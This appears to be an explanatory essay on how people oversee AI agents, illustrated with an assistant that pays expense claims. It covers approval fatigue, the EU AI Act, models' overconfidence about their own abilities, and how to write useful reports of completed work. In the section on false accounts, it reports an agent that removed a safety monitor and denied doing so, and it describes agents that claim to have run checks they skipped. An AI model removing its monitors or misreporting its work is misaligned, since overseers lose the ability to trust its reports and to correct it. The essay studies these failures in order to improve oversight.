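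An agent at level 4 is therefore much safer than one at level 5 only if the approver is paying attention. According to the Knight Institute essay, an agent that can do something dangerous after a simple user approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval, and a person's involvement can make results worse when the information is too complex for them to follow.

Developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent and still be required to show more reliability at higher levels. A developer can give a weak agent level 5 autonomy, but only evidence that the agent performs dependably, or a strict limit on the harm it can do, would justify that choice.

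### Who should carry the burden of oversight?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that developers of current agents leave nearly all the work of oversight to users without giving them the means to do it. Users have to pursue their own goals while following the agent's plan, judging each of its requests and foreseeing what might go wrong. Meanwhile, the agent produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them.

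Mitchell and colleagues also argue that overseeing an agent weakens the skills that oversight requires. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may make the problem worse if they train agents on users' approvals. Tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, so the agent learns to produce confident, oversimplified plans.

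The evidence for these claims varies in strength. The experiment with dangerous commands supports the claim that attention fades, but it covered only single sessions, so it can't show that people lose skills over months. Mitchell and colleagues base their claim about lost skills largely on research into other kinds of automation, people's own reports, and early studies of other uses of AI, including one that measured brain activity during essay writing. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more often suggests that some people become more active supervisors. The feedback loop through training is possible, but nobody has yet demonstrated it in a deployed agent.

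Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. This is a fair reply, but people have already adapted somewhat by moving from approving steps to monitoring.

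Mitchell and colleagues agree with others that better tools and explanations are needed, but not that these will solve the problem, because no interface can make up for a reviewer who is exhausted or lacks the expertise. Grunde-McLaughlin (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, also found that showing users the agent's process was important but had shortcomings. A separate difficulty was that users' ideas of a correct result were subjective and could change.

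The last objection is that well-aligned agents, which reliably do what people want, won't need supervision. Mitchell and colleagues reply that no such agents exist yet and that people's goals will still conflict. Auto mode is a stronger challenge to their view, because it already catches far more dangerous commands than the testers did. It moves part of the burden from users to the developer, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, but gives users even less practice at spotting the commands it misses.

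One set of proposals divides the work between developers and the organizations that use agents. Developers would limit what an agent can do without approval, group related actions for review, and let software check whatever doesn't need judgement. Organizations would give reviewers breaks, rotate them, have them do some of the work without AI, and stop rewarding them for sheer output. An Oregon State University abstract for a talk on agent oversight adds audit rights and clear lines of accountability.

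Under one of the proposals, an employer would plant known errors among an agent's requests and count how many the reviewer catches. This would also provide the catch rate needed for the rule for widening autonomy. Even 20 planted errors would be enough to tell a reviewer who catches 80% from one who catches 14%. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results to judge employees.

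The division makes sense because each party controls different safeguards. The developer can add a cancellation period to the payment system, the company can set the caps and decide how much time the officer has, and the officer is the best judge of whether a particular claim makes sense. If the company blames the officer for every payment that goes wrong, neither it nor the developer has much reason to improve the safeguards. In the survey of developers, 46% worried about being held responsible for code that they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs.

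#### The oversight duty in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Mitchell and colleagues summarise this as a duty to ensure that overseers can watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, remain alert to automation bias, and intervene or override the system. They object that such rules barely address whether anyone can realistically do all this at every decision.

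The duty doesn't apply yet, because the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems in the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An assistant that only sorts and pays expense claims would probably not count as high-risk.

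Regulators still have to decide what counts as effective oversight. Anthropic argues that they shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. It says they should ask instead whether people can monitor agents and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits when customers let them do more, but the evidence on permission prompts supports it on this point. Being able to intervene isn't enough either, since all 1,053 testers could have refused the dangerous command. Regulators could ask companies to show how many planted errors their overseers catch and how much damage an agent can do before somebody stops it.

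## What should an assistant say about its own abilities and work?

An officer who can't watch every payment has to rely partly on what the assistant reports. Before handing over a batch of expense claims, the officer may ask whether the assistant can manage it, and the assistant may answer wrongly because it has little information about its own abilities. When the officer later asks what it did, the assistant may make an honest mistake or claim to have done work it never did.

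### Why an assistant may not know what it can do

A language model learns mostly from text that people wrote before the model existed. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, came out in November 2025 with knowledge that ended around May. Training text describes older assistants, so a model may describe itself as if it were one of them.

Developers also add tools and settings around a model after training it, and keep changing them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record several such changes to ChatGPT in 2026. In January, OpenAI accidentally lowered GPT-5.2's thinking-time setting, then restored it in February. In March, it retired GPT-5.1 and moved existing conversations to newer models, so two answers in one conversation could come from different models. In May, it removed an editing workspace called canvas from GPT-5.5. None of these models could have learned about such changes from its training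 data.

A developer can solve part of the problem by including a current list of tools in the instructions the model receives with each conversation. The expense assistant can then report that it has a payment tool, but the list doesn't show how often its payments are right.

### Asking a model about itself

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. They ran nine sets of tests, covering topics such as bias, lying under pressure and ability, and asked each model to predict its results. In one set, they measured how often a model abandoned a right answer when the user objected, and asked it to predict this rate for different academic subjects. The table shows the correlation between various predictions and a model's actual behaviour, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

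| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its results under other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model, shown those same results | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
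| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The models seem able to predict something about how AI assistants behave in general, but almost nothing about how they themselves differ. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were no better at this than smaller models. Asking a model about "you" consistently made the answer more flattering. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

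Most of the tests were about conduct, but the one on ability is the most useful for the finance officer. Other models' scores predicted a model's strong and weak subjects well (0.83), because models largely find the same subjects hard. The model's own forecast from a description hardly predicted them (0.06). So the officer would probably learn more about which kinds of claim the assistant will have trouble with from other assistants' results than from asking it.

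Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of their own behaviour. This improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before. The officer has the same problem after an update.

A general claim such as "I'm good at accounting" wouldn't help much either. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that models' ratings of their own skill, based on a task description, were comparatively unreliable. Success also varied widely between tasks that used the same data, so skill at one accounting task is weak evidence of skill at another.

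### Estimates before, during and after a task

A model might judge its ability to do a particular task better than its ability in general. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. All the models were overconfident, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance.

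The researchers then offered models nine paid contracts in a row, each for one programming task. A model gained $1 for a success, lost $1 for a failure, and could decline any contract. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Models received the result of each contract they accepted. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and earned roughly nothing. Even the models that learned to decline still predicted a success rate above 50%. They became more profitable mainly by taking fewer contracts, and improved little at picking the right ones.

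Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. Three models attempted 100 difficult programming tasks, and other agents running on the same model estimated the chance of success. Some saw only the task and the existing code, while others reviewed the finished work. As in the Princeton study, a discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

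| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after reviewing the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Discrimination before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Discrimination after an ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Discrimination after a review that looked for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Seeing the finished work did not make estimates of success better at separating successes from failures, and may have made them worse. The test had only 100 tasks, so the differences between the methods could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from what makes the task hard. In one case, an agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the task depended on a technical name it couldn't look up. A reviewer that saw the finished code gave it an 82% chance,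 but the code failed.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the share of failed tasks that it rated at least 70% likely to have succeeded, from 72% to 45%, but raised the cost of each review from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the estimates fell by about the same amount on successes and failures, so the instruction didn't make the reviewer better at telling them apart. A simple statistical correction to the original estimates worked better. For the other two models, the estimates fell more on failures, which is what a user needs, but this could be chance.

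The two studies found different trends in confidence during a task. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. In Kaddour and colleagues' later study, the average estimated chance of success for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, whether or not the attempt eventually succeeded. The studies used different models and tasks. Barkan and colleagues also asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate one. A user could not tell from either pattern when to step in.

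Asking several assistants for a prediction doesn't necessarily help. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether a task would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. A finance officer who took their agreement as confirmation would usually have been misled. Newer models may be better judges of their own work, but a user needs test results to know that.

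### How wording affects users

A model's wording may not convey its internal confidence, even when that confidence is informative. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared a model's confidence in its answers with people's confidence in the same answers. They call the difference the calibration gap. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model and the people can tell right answers from wrong ones. People generally overestimated how accurate the answers were, according to UC Irvine (2025), where the researchers work.

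Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence. How well this works depends on how accurate that confidence is. More candid wording from the coding agents would have conveyed a 73% chance of success for work that succeeded 35% of the time.

How an assistant phrases doubt may matter too. Kim and colleagues tested this in 2024 with medical questions. When answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right overall. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. One possible reason is that readers take "it's not clear" as a comment on the subject rather than on the answer.

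### Why a caveat on every answer is useless

An assistant could avoid ever sounding too sure by adding "I may be wrong" to everything. To see why this doesn't help, consider how a caveat should change a user's estimate:

odds of an error after a caveat = odds before × (share of wrong answers with a caveat ÷ share of right answers with a caveat)

A caveat is informative only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. If every answer has a caveat, seeing one doesn't change the odds that an answer is wrong. The same is true if caveats appear at random, because right and wrong answers are then equally likely to have one.

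Suppose 100 expense claims contain five errors. As before, an error costs $200, and a $6 check catches 80% of errors. The officer checks every claim that has a caveat and no others.

| Where the caveat appears | Claims checked | Errors caught on average | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 claims | 100 | 4 | $200 |
| 10 claims at random | 10 | 0.4 | $20 |
| 4 of the 5 wrong claims and 6 right ones | 10 | 3.2 | $580 |

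In the last row, the chance of an error is 40% when there is a caveat and about 1% when there isn't, compared with 5% overall. The officer saves more money while making a tenth as many checks.

A model that relied on a general sense of confidence probably couldn't place its caveats that well, since the coding agents were poor at telling their successes from their failures. But it can often report a specific problem, such as an unreadable total on a receipt. The officer can act on that without knowing how well the model estimates its own chances of success.

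### False accounts of completed work

An agent that reports success after a failure may have misjudged its work. The overconfident reviews of failed code show how easily this can happen. A false report about the agent's own actions, such as a claim that it ran a test when it didn't, is more serious. Poor judgement doesn't excuse it, because the agent only had to report what it did.

AI agents do sometimes give false reports of their own actions. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. One incident doesn't show how common such false reports are. Neither do the false accounts in Zhong and colleagues' reports of file damage, because they come from cases where something had already gone wrong.

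Even a low rate of false reports is a problem because the user can't tell from the wording which ones are false. Suppose an agent reports running the tests on all 100 tasks but ran them on only 95. Its reports don't show which five it skipped. A log written by the testing software would identify them, provided the agent can't edit the log.

For payments, too, the interface can show the number of payments, the amounts and the confirmation codes directly from the bank's system instead of having the model report them. Users still need the model's own account of things that system doesn't record, such as why the model chose one exchange rate over another.

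### What developers ask of their models

Both Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that set out how their models should behave. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) in training its models. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it last revised in October 2026.

| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own work | Be honest about what it did and didn't do, and about its mistakes | Be truthful about what it knows and does |
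| Uncertainty | Express neither more nor less confidence than it has | Be truthful about what it is uncertain of, and disclose assumptions or ask when a request is unclear or an action is costly |
| The user's judgement | Encourage independent thinking over dependence on the model | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves |

The constitution justifies its high standard partly by AI's growing influence. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, it argues that people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them, "both about themselves and about the world."

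OpenAI's summary of its values, given in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), is similar. The Model Spec also has more specific rules, and OpenAI's release notes list a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", added in August. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the October revision, the model must not claim to have saved, deleted or forgotten something unless it knows this is true. In one of the Spec's examples, which is close to the expense assistant, an agent pays invoices automatically but asks first if the bank details on one have changed.

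Since the October revision, users can override the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change but notes that it may make little practical difference, given what users could already permit. A company that lets staff switch off reports of side effects should at least keep a log.

#### Do the models comply?

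These documents state aims. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI describes the Spec as a target that its models don't yet fully meet. In the constitution, Anthropic likewise warns that Claude may fall short of the ideals described there, and promises to be open about this, for example in its system cards.

OpenAI tested how well its models follow the Model Spec, using 596 short conversations that covered all the Spec's text-related sections (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026). GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. With this many conversations, the difference between the two Thinking models could easily be chance. Newer models were also better on honesty and transparency.

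The test provides little evidence about how assistants report on completed work, because it left out tasks where an agent uses tools, which OpenAI measures separately. It also used everyday requests with no attempt to trick the model, and it predates both the August section on capabilities and the October revision. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the answers, including its own, which may have helped it get the highest score. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it matters in real use.

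A model could also follow a rule on honesty and still be wrong about itself, because training it to be honest won't give it knowledge that it lacks. An agent that sincerely reports 73% confidence but succeeds only 35% of the time complies with a rule against overstating its confidence.

### Two reports on forty payments

Suppose the assistant pays 40 expense claims on a Friday afternoon. It could report, "Done. All 40 claims paid." Or it could report the same work like this:

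- **Paid:** 40 claims, with the bank's confirmation for each.
- **Checked:** 36 amounts against their receipts.
- **Not checked:** 4 amounts, because the receipts were unreadable. These payments used the figures on the claim forms.
- **Assumed:** 3 foreign claims should use the exchange rate on the day of payment.
- **Can be undone:** any payment, until 5 p.m. today.

Both reports are true, but only the second shows the officer where to look. Suppose each of the four unchecked claims has a 20% chance of being wrong. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that company policy requires the rate on the day of purchase, which would make all three foreign claims wrong, and that each of the other 33 claims has a 1% chance of being wrong. The expected number of errors is then 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.33, or about two.

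An officer who reads "Done" and knows only that about 5% of claims are wrong should check them all. That costs 40 × $6 = $240 and saves about $325, for a net gain of $85. An officer with the longer report can check the four unreadable receipts and look up the exchange-rate policy once. If the lookup also costs $6 of the officer's time and catches the mistake 80% of the time, the five checks cost $30 and save $272, for a net gain of $242. The remaining claims aren't worth checking.

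The timing of the report matters as much as the list of doubts in it, because the savings depend on the officer still being able to cancel a wrong payment. An officer who reads the report on Monday may find every error but be too late to recover any of the money, so the assistant should send the report while the payments can still be stopped. The assistant would have done better to ask about the four unreadable receipts before paying them.

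The calculation also assumes that the report is accurate. If the assistant skipped 3 of the 36 comparisons it reported making, a random check of 10 has a 64% chance of including at least one skipped comparison. But repeating a comparison shows only whether the amount is right, so the officer would need the log to find out whether the assistant made that comparison.

### Can a candid report raise trust too far?

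A clear account of what an assistant did may persuade the officer that the work is better than it is. Research has found that longer explanations raised people's confidence without a matching gain in accuracy, and that developers trusted Waypoint's well-organized plans more but did no better on a quiz about them. Admitting a few small doubts could also make everything else look more thoroughly checked than it was. If the assistant misreads an exchange rate without noticing, it won't list the error under "not checked" or "assumed".

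The assistant should keep its report short and put the unresolved items first, each with a link to something the officer can inspect, such as the receipt or the bank's record. Going back to "Done" would not protect against misplaced trust and would leave the officer with nothing to check. The officer should still check a small random sample of the claims the assistant didn't comment on, because only that part of the routine can find errors the assistant missed.

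None of the experiments described here tested a report like this one. A company could test one by preparing batches with known errors, including some the report doesn't mention, and giving half its reviewers the short version and half the long one. If reviewers with the long report catch more of the flagged errors but fewer of the others, the report directs their attention well but makes them too trusting elsewhere. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on what share of errors the assistant can flag. The company can accept some loss of vigilance on the rest if the assistant flags four in five, as in the caveat example, but a persuasive report could do more harm than good if it flags one in five.
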